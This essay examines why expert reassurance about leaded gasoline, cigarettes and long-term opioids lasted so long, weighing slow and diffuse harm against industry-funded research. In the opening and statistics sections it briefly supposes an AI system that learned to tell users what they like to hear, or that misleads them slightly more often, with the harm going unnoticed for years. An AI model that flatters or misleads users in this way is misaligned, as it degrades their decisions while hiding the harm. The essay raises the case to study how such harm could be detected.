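# Slow and Scattered Harms and the Persistence of Reassuring Scientific Consensus: Lead, Tobacco, Opioids and Misaligned AI

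## Three products judged safe, and what has to be explained

Experts in the United States long regarded leaded gasoline, cigarettes and long-term prescription opioids as safe, or at least as not shown to be dangerous. All three turned out to do harm on a very large scale. The harm built up over years and showed mainly in statistics: children's average test scores, lung cancer death rates, and counts of addiction and overdose. An AI system that harmed many people gradually, each only a little at a time, could likewise have much the same clean record as a safe one for years.

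There was a reassuring consensus about all three products, meaning a prevailing expert view that a product is safe as used, or that no good evidence of harm exists. The second claim is weaker, but people easily went from accepting it to accepting the first. A consensus in this sense doesn't have to be unanimous, and leaded gasoline and cigarettes both had eminent critics early on.

### What the experts said

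Leaded gasoline was motor fuel with a small amount of tetraethyl lead, which keeps an engine from "knocking" when fuel ignites too early. It went on sale in early 1923. Workers at the plants that made the additive soon began to die of lead poisoning, and the makers withdrew it in May 1925. The Surgeon General, head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference and appointed seven experts to study the risk to the public. After a seven-month study of 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, they reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. Nriagu (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the committee never called the fuel safe. It warned that longer use might cause slower, less obvious disease, and asked for the research to continue. But the public heard that leaded gasoline had been found safe,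 and sales resumed that June.

The theory that prevailed afterwards was promoted chiefly by Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician whose laboratory the lead industry funded. Kehoe held that lead is a natural part of the environment, that people taking in ordinary amounts come to excrete as much as they absorb, and that poisoning begins only above a threshold. For young children he put the threshold at 0.08 milligrams per 100 grams of blood, or roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl), the unit doctors now use. Others set it somewhat lower. According to Bellinger and Bellinger (2006), only levels above 60 µg/dl were considered toxic as late as the 1960s. Poisoning meant an illness that a doctor could diagnose, and exposure below the threshold was harmless by definition. The median American preschool child had a level of 15 µg/dl in the late 1970s, so the theory classed nearly everyone as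 safe.

The reassuring consensus on lead began to weaken in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the "normal" lead in American bodies was at least a hundred times the natural amount. A Senate subcommittee examined the issue the next year. Officials lowered the threshold for an elevated blood lead level in children to 40 µg/dl in 1971 and, in further steps, to 10 in 1991. Needleman and Gee record in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in December 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged that lead could damage the brain of a person with no acute symptoms. This is a reasonable date for when the old view stopped being the official one.

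The early reassurance about cigarettes came more from common sense than from a theory. Machine-made cigarettes had become the main form of tobacco by the 1930s, and by then, according to the Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*, common sense held that smoking in moderation was not a health hazard. Doctors mostly shared this view, and Gardner and Brandt (2006), in *The Doctors' Choice Is America's Choice*, note that a majority of physicians smoked in the 1930s and 1940s. One physician, James Walsh, warned the young in 1937 against the abuse of cigarettes, but added that many colleagues smoked 20 or 30 a day and were perfectly healthy. The idea of moderation was generous by later standards. When *Consumer Reports* advised its readers in 1953 to cut down to a moderate level, it meant no more than a pack a day.

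By then studies linking smoking to lung cancer had begun to appear, and the reassurance shifted from a claim that smoking was safe to a claim that the question was open. In December 1953 the heads of the large tobacco companies met to plan a joint response, which included their own research committee, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). On 4 January 1954 TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) ran as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It said that the companies believed their products were "not injurious to health", but it mostly argued that lung cancer had many causes, that the authorities disagreed about them, and that there was "no proof" that smoking was one of them.

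Many doctors found that position reasonable. In 1959, weeks after the Surgeon General had named smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer, an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* said that neither side had enough evidence to settle the matter. Expert opinion in the United States is usually said to have changed in 1964, when a report by the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) recounts how the companies went on denying it for decades, but by then the medical profession no longer agreed with them.

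Opioids are the family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. Federal guidelines of the 1990s already treated them as an essential part of care for acute pain and cancer pain. The change came in their use for chronic pain from other causes, such as a bad back, where treatment might last for years. *The Use of Opioids for the Treatment of Chronic Pain*, a four-page consensus statement, set out the reassuring view of this use. The American Academy of Pain Medicine, which represented physicians who specialise in pain, and the American Pain Society, which also included nurses, psychologists and scientists, approved the statement in the summer of 1996 and published it in 1997. A committee of thirteen wrote it under J. David Haddox, with the pain specialist Russell Portenoy as consultant.

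Its central section addresses doctors' reasons for being reluctant to prescribe opioids. It states that studies show a low rate of new addiction when patients take opioids for pain, but it gives no figure and names no study. It also states that dangerously slowed breathing tends to be brief and occurs mostly in patients new to the drugs. According to the section, tolerance, the need for rising doses to get the same relief, had not proved a common obstacle, and most opioids appeared to have no fixed upper limit on the dose. It describes efforts to keep the drugs off the illicit market as proper but says they should not interfere with prescribing for pain.

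The same document contains cautions that later summaries tend to omit. The societies asked readers not to take it as support for imprudent use. Doctors were to assess the patient fully before any trial of opioids, explain the risks, and review the treatment periodically for signs of misuse or a decline in the patient's ability to function. The societies also conceded that no nationally accepted consensus on treating chronic non-cancer pain yet existed, so they were trying to create a consensus as much as to report one. They had some success. The Canadian Pain Society's task force (Jovey, Ennis and colleagues) adapted its own statement, *Use of opioid analgesics for the treatment of chronic noncancer pain*, in part from the American one.

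The end of this consensus is harder to date. The two American societies commissioned a new review of the evidence, which led to *Clinical guidelines for the use of chronic opioid therapy* (2009). The guideline still judged that long-term opioids can help carefully selected and monitored patients, but it called the evidence limited and the potential harms serious, a much more cautious tone than in 1997. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, so 2016 is a reasonable end date.

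The three reassurances differ in what evidence would have refuted them. Clear evidence of damage in children with blood lead below 60 µg/dl would refute the threshold for lead, and eventually did. The tobacco industry said there was "no proof" without saying what would count as proof, so no particular finding could contradict it. The pain societies attached no number to "low", so it is difficult to say what rate of addiction among patients would have shown them to be wrong.

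### Kinds of harm and kinds of evidence

Latent harm appears long after the exposure that causes it. Lung cancer is the standard example. A person who starts smoking at eighteen may fall ill in their fifties or sixties. The time between first exposure and recognisable disease is called the latency period. When it is long, a product can spread through a whole population before the first large wave of illness arrives.

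Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that it shows up in statistics but seldom in a single case. Suppose that lead lowers a population's average IQ by five points, from 100 to 95. Bellinger and Bellinger observe that this is only slightly more than an IQ test's measurement error, so nobody could find the loss by testing one child. Across the population, however, if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the share of people below 70 would rise from about 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 would fall by more than half.

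Subclinical harm is damage without symptoms that a doctor would recognise. A doctor in 1960 would have found nothing wrong with a child who had a blood lead level of 40 µg/dl but no stomach pain or convulsions, even if the lead had slowed the child's learning.

Opioids fit these categories less neatly, because an overdose is sudden and can be seen without statistics. But a single overdose does not show how often ordinary treatment leads to one, which is what the reassuring view got wrong.

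A harm signal is any observation E that is more likely if the product is harmful than if it is not, so that P(E | harmful) > P(E | harmless). The larger the ratio of these probabilities, the stronger the signal. The surgeon Alton Ochsner recalled going to see a lung-cancer autopsy as a medical student in 1910 because the disease was so rare. By the late 1930s he was seeing many lung-cancer patients and suspected cigarettes. The increase was a harm signal, but not a strong one, because better diagnosis, road tar or car exhaust might also have explained it.

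Researchers who want firmer evidence but cannot ethically run an experiment have two main designs. A case-control study starts from the disease, comparing people who have lung cancer with similar people who do not to see whether the patients smoked more. This is fairly quick and works for rare diseases, but it depends on a well-chosen comparison group and often on what people remember. A cohort study starts from the exposure, recording who smokes and then following smokers and non-smokers to see who falls ill. This avoids some of those weaknesses, but it takes longer and usually requires a great many participants.

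Both designs have to contend with confounding, which occurs when another factor accompanies the exposure and also affects the outcome, making the exposure look more or less harmful than it is. Lead poisoning was most common among poor children in run-down housing, and poverty can itself hold back a child's schooling. A researcher who finds low scores among children with high lead levels therefore has to separate the effect of lead from the effect of poverty. Confounding is a real problem, but it is also a convenient objection. The TIRC alleged confounding without naming a confounder when it claimed in its advertisement that the statistics against smoking could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life.

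The corresponding term for AI is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims or follows habits that its developers and users did not intend. A mild case would be an assistant that learned in training to tell people what they like to hear. Its users might make slightly worse decisions for years without any one of them having a reason to complain. Misalignment can also take far more dramatic forms, which may or may not be as hard to see in advance.

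### Three dates and the question they serve

We can say that a consensus lasted too long only if we know when it could have ended, and three dates help establish this. The detectable date is the earliest date on which a competent, independent team could have shown the harm with existing methods. The detection date is when a study first showed it convincingly. The acceptance date is when most of the relevant experts had given up the reassuring view. These dates divide the life of a mistaken consensus into three periods: one when nobody could have shown the harm, one when somebody could have but nobody did, and one when the evidence existed but most experts were not yet persuaded.

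The detectable date is the hardest to establish, because it is when a study that nobody carried out could have found the harm. It also depends on which harm is in question. When almost 90 percent of American preschool children had blood lead above 10 µg/dl, researchers could hardly find enough children below that level to test whether 10 was harmful. Harm at much higher levels could have been detected much earlier.

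The question here is why these views lasted so long. Why they arose is a different and often easier question: in 1925 hardly anyone had data on how exhaust fumes affected the public, and in 1996 pain specialists had grounds for thinking that doctors left many patients to suffer. Why sales continued is also a separate question. Americans went on buying cigarettes after 1964, and Algeria, the last country to give up leaded gasoline for cars, did so only in 2021 (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*), long after experts had stopped defending it. A product can also leave the market for reasons unrelated to health. Some of the pressure to remove lead from American fuel arose because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers were introducing.

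There are four main explanations for why experts judged these products safe. One is that the harm was too slow and too small for the methods of the time to detect, so the experts were mistaken but not unreasonable. Another is that the industries paid for much of the science and used it to keep reassuring people after the evidence pointed to harm. A third is that no agency, company or profession had a duty to look for the harm, so nobody did the studies that would have revealed it. The last is that these causes worked together, because weak and ambiguous evidence is what allows industry money to influence scientific opinion.

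The dates below mark the reassuring view among American experts, and apart from 1926 and 1964 they are approximate.

| Product | Reassuring claim | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Lead in the blood does no harm below a threshold (60 to 80 µg/dl) | 1926 | Between 1966 and 1977 |
| Cigarettes | Until about 1950: moderate smoking is no hazard. From 1954: nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer | 1930s | 1964 |
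| Long-term opioids for chronic pain | Patients who take opioids for pain seldom become addicted, and most of the drugs have no fixed upper dose | 1996–97 | Weaker by 2009, over by about 2016 |

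## The view that the harm was too slow and too small to notice

The most charitable explanation for the experts' long reassurance is that they made an honest mistake. People who hold this view argue that the harm was hard to notice because it came late, was small or uncertain in each person, sometimes reached so many people that no unexposed group was left for comparison, and produced signs that had other plausible causes.

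### Harm that comes late

The best-measured delay is between smoking and lung cancer. Bui, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea*, studied 29,904 people who smoked at the time of a health check in 2009 or 2010 and later developed lung cancer. On average, the men had started smoking 42.6 years before diagnosis and the women 34.4 years before.

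The interval between starting to smoke and developing lung cancer is not an incubation period like that of an infection. Men who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day fell ill younger than men who smoked ten or fewer (at a median age of 66 rather than 74), but the average interval was about 43 years in both groups. People who started smoking after 30 had shorter intervals than those who started earlier, mostly because lung cancer tends to develop around the age of 70 whenever the smoking began. The researchers had to calculate the starting age from how long people said they had smoked, and had to exclude everyone who had quit.

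The delay looks shorter when measured across a whole country. Smoking among Korean men peaked around 1985, and their lung cancer death rate peaked about 15 years later, in 2000. Such gaps depend heavily on the method of calculation, and Bui and colleagues cite estimates from 6 to 37 years for Spain alone. Some cancers also appear well before the average interval has passed. The intervals between Korean men's first cigarette and their lung cancer had a standard deviation of 12.5 years. If they followed a bell curve, about 4 percent of the cancers would appear within 20 years and about 16 percent within 30.

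The delay also misled researchers who did study the harm, because it made the risk seem smaller than it was. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) reports that American cigarette consumption averaged one a day in 1910, four in 1930 and ten in 1950. Few of the middle-aged smokers in the early studies had therefore smoked heavily since their youth, and smoking in those early years greatly affects the risk. Someone who smokes a pack a day from age 15 to 45 has a far higher risk of lung cancer than someone who smokes two packs a day from 30 to 45, although both have smoked the same number of cigarettes.

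American women took up smoking later than men, and their death rates show how far early data could understate the risk. Women who smoked died of lung cancer at 3 times the rate of women who had never smoked in the 1960s, 13 times in the 1980s and 26 times in the 2000s. The rate among women who had never smoked hardly changed, so the increase came from the smokers, more and more of whom had smoked all their adult lives. A study of a million American men and women that began in 1959 found a markedly higher risk among men who smoked, but not among women who smoked. A scientist who assumed the 1960s ratio would hold would have told a girl just starting to smoke that her risk was about a ninth of what it turned out to be.

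Some of the resulting patterns looked like evidence against the cigarette theory. Stocks (1966), in *Recent epidemiological studies of lung cancer mortality cigarette smoking and air pollution*, compared smoking and lung cancer deaths in eight places in northern Europe. The correlation between the average number of cigarettes and the death rate was 0.80 among men aged 35 to 44, but fell to 0.56 at ages 45 to 54 and 0.27 at ages 55 to 64. This seems backwards if smoking does its damage slowly. Stocks called the pattern "incomprehensible" on current ideas and considered whether smoking and dirty air harmed only people who had already become susceptible. A likelier explanation is that how much a 60-year-old usually smoked was a poor guide to how much he had smoked at 20, though with so few places chance may also have contributed. Stocks was writing two years after the Surgeon General's committee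 had reached its verdict, so even people who knew the evidence well could find the pattern puzzling.

### A small effect on each person

Even a strong cause of death can be hard for a doctor to notice. Most smokers, for example, never get lung cancer. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* reports that in a long-running study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7 percent of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, yet 95 percent of those deaths occurred among smokers. James Walsh was probably accurate when he wrote in 1937 that many of his colleagues smoked heavily and were perfectly healthy.

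The harm from lead is harder to notice because it is typically a slightly lower test score rather than a disease. Suppose lead lowers exposed children's IQ by 4 points on average. How many children would a researcher have to test to detect this?

The answer depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. They also usually test at the 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the exposure is in fact harmless. For two groups of equal size, the number of children needed in each is

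n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, δ is the true difference between the groups, 1.96 is the value that corresponds to the 5 percent level, and 0.84 is the value for 80 percent power. With σ = 15 and δ = 4, n comes to about 220. The study needs some 440 children in all.

That assumes the researcher knows which children had high exposure. A single blood test mainly reflects the past few weeks, but the damage may have happened years earlier, so some children end up in the wrong group. If a quarter of each group belongs in the other, the "high" group averages 3 points below normal and the "low" group 1 point below, so the measured difference shrinks from 4 points to 2. Because δ is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of children needed, to about 880 per group. The same arithmetic applies to any small shift in a noisy measure,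 including a slight rise in how often an AI system misleads its users.

Bellinger and Bellinger recount that some critics dismissed the effect of lead as trivial because it was close to the measurement error of an IQ test. But such errors largely cancel in an average. With 220 children in each group, random variation typically moves the difference between the averages by only about 1.4 points, so a real gap of 4 points stands out.

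A small average loss also matters to a society. In a population of a million children, the 5-point fall described earlier would put about 25,000 more of them below 70. Nearly half of all the children below 70 would have scored that low without any lead, and a psychologist who tested every child could not tell which ones they were.

Doctors of the time thought of lead poisoning as a diagnosable illness, so the natural way to study it was to count sick children, which made the harm harder to detect than comparing average scores would have. A researcher comparing averages would need about 140 children per group to detect a 5-point loss. Counting the children who scored below 70 would require about 850 per group to detect the same loss, because most of the children would contribute almost no information.

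### Nobody left to compare with

All these calculations assume that an unexposed or lightly exposed group exists. In his 1985 paper "Sick individuals and sick populations", the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose considered what happens when it doesn't. If everyone in a country smoked 20 cigarettes a day, some people would still get lung cancer and others would not, but smoking could not explain the difference between them. A case-control study would find that patients and controls had smoked equally, and a cohort study would have no non-smokers to follow. Both would point to inherited susceptibility, and researchers might conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

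Rose argued that the reason one person falls ill and another does not can differ from the reason a disease is so common in a whole population. Studies within a population address only the first. To find a cause that everyone shares, researchers must compare populations with different exposures, or follow one population as its exposure changes. Rose gave the real example of soft drinking water, which some suspected of raising the rate of heart disease. Researchers found no link within Scotland, because all the water there is soft, but they did find one when they compared towns across Britain.

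Cigarettes came closer to this situation than we might expect. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. All but 2 of the cancer patients smoked, as did all but 27 of the controls. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* reprints the counts by daily amount, with 168 of the cancer patients smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 84 of the controls. The odds of lung cancer were about 27 times higher for these heavy smokers than for non-smokers, though this figure is very imprecise because it rests on only two non-smoking patients. If Britain had had no male non-smokers, and the baseline had instead been men who smoked fewer than five a day (33 patients and 55 controls), the odds for the same heavy smokers would have been only about 3.3 times higher, which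 sceptics could have explained away much more easily.

Leaded gasoline was a nearly perfect case of Rose's problem, since everyone breathed the exhaust. Bellinger and Bellinger describe a 1972 study that found no difference in health between children whose blood lead averaged 58 µg/dl and a control group. The controls averaged 38 µg/dl, and some had as much as 55. The author concluded that poor parenting and deprivation, not lead, had caused the developmental problems in both groups.

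Such a comparison can miss much of the harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each µg/dl lowers a child's IQ by a quarter of a point. The exposed children would have lost 14.5 points and the controls 9.5, but the study could detect only the 5-point difference. That difference would be even smaller if each of the first few micrograms does more damage than each one after, as some later research suggests.

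Comparing populations can overcome this problem. Swedish men never took up cigarettes as widely as other Western men, largely because they used snus, a smokeless tobacco. Jha reports that the peak lung cancer death rate among Swedish men in their late fifties was a quarter of the British peak. But populations differ in many ways. Stocks had to weigh the effect of cigarettes against that of the smoke in Liverpool's air, which was about six times as dense as Helsinki's. For lead, finding a less exposed population itself required research, and Clair Patterson eventually used estimates of natural levels as the comparison.

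### Signs with other explanations

Signs of harm stop being persuasive when people have another explanation that accounts for them equally well. The children with the most lead in their bodies were often poor, so their difficulties at school already seemed to have obvious causes. When children ate flakes of lead paint, doctors also blamed mothers for poor supervision, treating behaviour that should have drawn attention to the hazard as evidence about the family.

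Opioids are the clearest example, because some signs of addiction are also things a patient in severe pain would do. The body adapts to repeated doses, so the same dose gives less relief and stopping causes withdrawal, which is itself painful. This physical dependence is a normal response to long use. Addiction also involves craving, loss of control and continued use despite harm. Clinicians now diagnose addiction as opioid use disorder, which requires at least two of eleven signs within a year. Four or more signs make it moderate or severe.

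Patients whose first course of opioids is longer are much more likely to keep taking them. Shah, Hayes and Martin (2017), in *Characteristics of Initial Prescription Episodes and Likelihood of Long-Term Opioid Use*, followed 1.3 million American adults who had taken no opioids for at least six months before their first prescription. The probability of still taking them a year later was 6.0 percent for patients prescribed at least one day of treatment, 13.5 percent if the first episode lasted at least 8 days, and 29.9 percent if it lasted at least 31. These patients were not necessarily addicted, and people with lasting pain naturally get longer prescriptions, so the drugs did not cause all of the increase. *Feasibility of a tapering opioids prescription program for trauma patients* cites research in which long-term use raised the odds of an opioid use disorder by 15 to 122 times, depending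 on the dose.

A doctor whose patient asked early for more of the drug could read this as a sign of addiction or of pain. In 1989 David Weissman and David Haddox, who later led the committee behind the 1997 consensus statement, introduced the term "pseudoaddiction" for behaviour that looked like addiction but came from undertreated pain. They applied it to a 17-year-old with leukaemia and pneumonia who had severe chest pain. Walther Global Palliative Care's *I see little wrong with the term “pseudoaddiction”* quotes their account at length. The hospital gave him 5 milligrams of morphine every four to six hours as needed. He kept asking for more before the next dose was due, and the staff wrote in his notes that he was becoming addicted. A pain team then put him on a stronger regular schedule. His pain was under control within a day, and his need for the drugs fell within several days as the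 pneumonia cleared.

The diagnosis was probably right for this patient, who had an obvious source of pain and got better quickly. Walther Global Palliative Care argues that later misuse of the idea does not make it false. The trouble began when doctors applied the idea to people with chronic pain, which may never clear up. The proposed test was to give more of the drug and see whether the troubling behaviour stopped. But as Greene and Chambers (2015) point out in *Pseudoaddiction*, an addicted person will also stop asking for a while after getting more. Withdrawal causes pain too, so a patient can truthfully report pain and be addicted at the same time.

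Greene and Chambers found 224 publications that used the term "pseudoaddiction", none of which had tested whether it could be told apart from addiction. To a doctor who accepted the idea, rising demand for the drug became a reason to raise the dose rather than a sign of harm.

The same ambiguity affects measured rates of addiction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) describes a study of patients who had recently begun long-term opioid use. Over 12 months, about 22 percent began to misuse their medicine, for example by taking more than prescribed, and about 9 percent began to take it for its pleasant effects. Between 3 and 6 percent developed a moderate or severe opioid use disorder by the standard criteria. When the researchers excluded most symptoms that patients attributed to pain, that figure fell to between 1 and 2 percent.

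Other estimates vary even more. *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy?* cites an earlier review of 26 studies, nearly all without a control group, in which 0.27 percent of patients showed signs of addiction. *Opioid Use and Prescription Opioid Use Disorder* reports a much higher rate among chronic pain patients at a clinic.

| Source | Patients | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review cited in *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy?* | 26 studies of long-term treatment | Signs of addiction | 0.27% |
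| FDA | New long-term users | New moderate or severe disorder in 12 months, most pain-related symptoms excluded | 1–2% |
| FDA | New long-term users | New moderate or severe disorder in 12 months, standard criteria | 3–6% |
| *Opioid Use and Prescription Opioid Use Disorder* | 159 long-term users at a pain clinic | Mild, moderate or severe disorder in the past 12 months | 21% |
| Study cited by Greene and Chambers | Patients on long-term treatment | Disorder at any time in life | 35% |

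The rows count different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A new moderate or severe case within one year will be rarer than a disorder of any severity at any time in life. Still, a specialist in the 1990s who wanted to believe that addiction was rare could find respectable support.

Overdose leaves less room for interpretation, but it was uncommon enough for a single doctor to miss the pattern. A second study that the FDA describes followed about 220,000 new long-term users. Within five years, between 1.5 and 4 percent had an overdose, and over the whole study about 17 percent of first overdoses were fatal. The researchers lost track of about 80 percent of the patients before five years had passed, and some of the overdoses may have involved illegal drugs. A doctor with 20 long-term patients could expect less than one overdose in five years. If one did occur, the doctor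 could easily blame it on the patient's history, particularly since a past drug or alcohol problem was one of the strongest risk factors.

### How much of the delay this explains

The difficulties were real, but the studies did not need to be very large. A study of lead needed 440 children, or about 1,760 if exposure was poorly measured. In the 1950s Doll and Hill were following some 40,000 British doctors, and American researchers enrolled 180,000 men for one study of smoking and a million people for the next. Testing several hundred schoolchildren would have been affordable long before anyone did it. Herbert Needleman's well-known 1979 study of lead and intelligence compared just 158 children.

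A defender of the honest-mistake view can reply that the main obstacle was confounding by poverty, which is as misleading in a study of 2,000 children as in one of 200. A larger sample does not remove this confounding, so a good study also had to record the parents' income and schooling, and preferably their own test scores. Collecting this information makes the work slower and more expensive, but it requires no new science.

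The lack of unexposed children is a better defence, but only a partial one. It explains why nobody could easily test whether 10 µg/dl was harmful in the 1970s. However, the reassuring view put the threshold at 60 or more, and comparing children at 40 with children at 15 would have been enough to challenge it. Both groups existed. In the late 1970s the median for preschool children was 15, and Bellinger and Bellinger report that 18.5 percent of poor Black children had more than 30. The controls in the 1972 study had too much lead because researchers chose them from children whose levels were then considered normal, even though children with less lead existed.

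The delay between smoking and illness explains the reassurance about cigarettes well for the decades when few people had smoked long enough to fall ill, but poorly for the later years. Although the early studies understated the eventual danger, the effect they found was already enormous. Jha notes that in Doll and Hill's study of doctors, men who smoked 35 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at 40 times the rate of non-smokers.

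Opioids fit the view worst. Overdoses accumulated over years, but addiction and misuse appeared within months, and the FDA's figures on them came from questioning about 2,200 patients over a single year. Even a study of 300 patients would have been informative, because we would expect about one case of addiction at the older review's rate of 0.27 percent, and 9 to 18 cases at a rate of 3 to 6 percent. Patients in the 1990s may have differed from those in the later study, but a researcher in 1997 could have asked them the same kinds of questions.

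The honest-mistake view does explain why nobody discovered these harms by accident. A paediatrician could not notice 4 missing IQ points, and a family doctor with a few long-term opioid patients might see one become addicted and think little of it. Doctors could practise for decades without correcting the error. A study of a few hundred people with a suitable comparison group could have challenged the reassuring views of lead and opioids, but somebody would have had to set out to do it.

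## The view that industry money kept the reassurance alive

The companies that sold leaded gasoline, cigarettes and opioids could easily have paid for studies of a few hundred people, but they had strong reasons not to want the answer. Many historians think this, more than the difficulty of the science, explains why the reassurance lasted so long. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, William Kovarik, Jerome Nriagu and Herbert Needleman have made this case about lead, and Robert Proctor and Allan Brandt about tobacco. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), and the epidemiologist David Michaels, in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), extend it to other industries. Michaels took his title from a 1969 memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, whose writer described doubt as the company's product.

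On this account, expert uncertainty about a product's safety helps a company nearly as much as proof that the product is safe, because regulators and doctors tend to wait until the experts agree. A company can therefore benefit without faking data, by paying for good research on other questions, hiring sincere sceptics, or repeating a weak finding until it seems well established. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive quoted in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, described tobacco as two industries, one that makes and sells cigarettes and another that works full-time at fostering doubt.

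Lead companies paid for nearly all the research, tobacco companies paid to keep a dispute going, and the maker of OxyContin paid to spread a reassurance that already existed.

### One laboratory for lead

General Motors tried to control the research on leaded gasoline from the beginning. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to the exhaust under a contract that let the company control the results and when they were released. On 31 October 1924, a few days after workers began dying at a refinery in New Jersey, the bureau announced that a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets seemed unlikely. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, objected that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had already refused an offer to study the additive for General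 Motors because the terms left too little freedom.

Executives also misled people about whether lead could be replaced. Thomas Midgley, who ran the laboratory that developed the additive, told chemists in April 1925 that it was the only available material that could reduce engine knock, though he had written three years earlier that alcohol and benzene were known to do so. In September 1925 Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately to Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, that benzene blends were at least as good as leaded gasoline. People naturally ask for stronger evidence of harm before they give up something they believe they cannot replace, so the claim that lead had no substitute could help keep it in use even though it had no bearing on whether lead was harmful.

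Kettering hired Robert Kehoe in May 1924 to investigate the hazards at the plants that made the additive. Kehoe was 30 and had held a medical degree for four years. He later directed the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati while serving as a professor there and as medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Nriagu reports that the lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of the research, and paid all of Kehoe's salary except for one dollar a year, which came from the university. Kehoe was open about the industry's funding, telling a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that the makers and distributors of lead additives had sponsored most of the research on lead in the general population.

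Kovarik breaks Kehoe's theory into four claims: lead in the body is natural, the body can cope with it, it is harmless below a threshold, and the public's exposure is far below that threshold.

The first claim depended on finding lead in people whom the industry had not exposed. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes how Kehoe first tested workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive. They had lead in their blood, and he concluded that lead was a normal part of the body. When critics pointed out that these workers had breathed the air of a lead plant, he travelled to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the people there too. But the villagers cooked and ate from pottery containing lead, which Kehoe had measured and dismissed. Both control groups were contaminated, so neither could show what a natural level was.

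Kehoe based the second and third claims on experiments with volunteers, who ate or breathed set amounts of lead for months and sometimes years. He compared how much lead they took in with how much they excreted and concluded that the two usually came into balance. He also looked for the level at which a physical examination would reveal poisoning, which led to the threshold of 80 µg/dl. Kovarik gives a threshold of 60 for children, but Kehoe himself gave 80 for them in 1966.

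This method could show only what level of lead made people recognisably ill. A healthy adult with a blood lead level of 70 µg/dl was no evidence about whether 70, or 40, slowed a child's learning. At the 1966 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Edmund Muskie, asked whether medical opinion agreed that lead did no harm below the level that caused poisoning. Kehoe conceded that few people would be as certain as he was, but added that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

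The claim about the public's exposure also had problems. Kehoe testified that the amount of lead in Cincinnati's air had not risen since the 1930s, despite the great increase in traffic, and he credited cleaner coal. Needleman points out that the laboratory took a larger share of its early samples than its later ones near industrial sites, which alone may explain the apparent decline. Clair Patterson told the same subcommittee that the government's own sampling network showed that lead in the city's air was increasing.

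Lead research had hardly any of the rival laboratories that would normally catch errors like these. Needleman writes that for about fifty years virtually all the money for lead research came from industry, and most of it went to Kehoe. One Public Health Service official called it extremely unusual for a single small group to do all the research on a medical question. Even the federal committee of 1926 relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory to estimate how much lead came out of an exhaust pipe.

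The central theory may have come from Midgley, the product's developer, rather than from research. Frank Howard recalled in 1960 that Midgley had pointed out from the outset that everyone took in lead and excreted it, so the only question was the balance between the two. Howard added that the companies had thought this settled the matter. If Howard remembered correctly, Kehoe spent decades supporting an idea that Midgley had suggested.

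### Pressure on other researchers

Industry had a monopoly on lead research partly because few others were interested and partly because others were discouraged. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Kovarik recounts that lead industry officials offered Byers research support and, when he refused, threatened a lawsuit. The research did not continue. These children had been ill enough for a diagnosis, so the study did not by itself refute the idea of a threshold. But it suggested that lead could do lasting damage to children's behaviour. The obvious next step was to examine children with less lead in their bodies, but Needleman's study of children with no diagnosed poisoning did not appear until 36 years later.

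In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that typical levels of lead were far above natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended publishing it so that others could see how wrong it was and demolish it. According to Needleman, visitors from Ethyl then tried, in Patterson's words, to "buy me out" with research money. Soon after, Patterson lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a large one with the American Petroleum Institute, and some trustees of the California Institute of Technology tried to get him fired. Needleman cites a letter from Patterson for this account, and nobody has shown that the companies were behind the Public Health Service's decision. Patterson found other funding and continued the work.

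Industry also had a large part in the first major review of the evidence. In 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency paid for a National Academy of Sciences report on airborne lead. No member of the committee had worked on the subject, and the organisers left out Patterson and other leading researchers who thought the danger serious. They appointed Kehoe and scientists from DuPont and Ethyl as consultants. They assigned the sections on adult epidemiology and lead additives to Gordon Stopps of DuPont, who had maintained for years that the additive was harmless. An Academy official defended these choices by saying that the consultants served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

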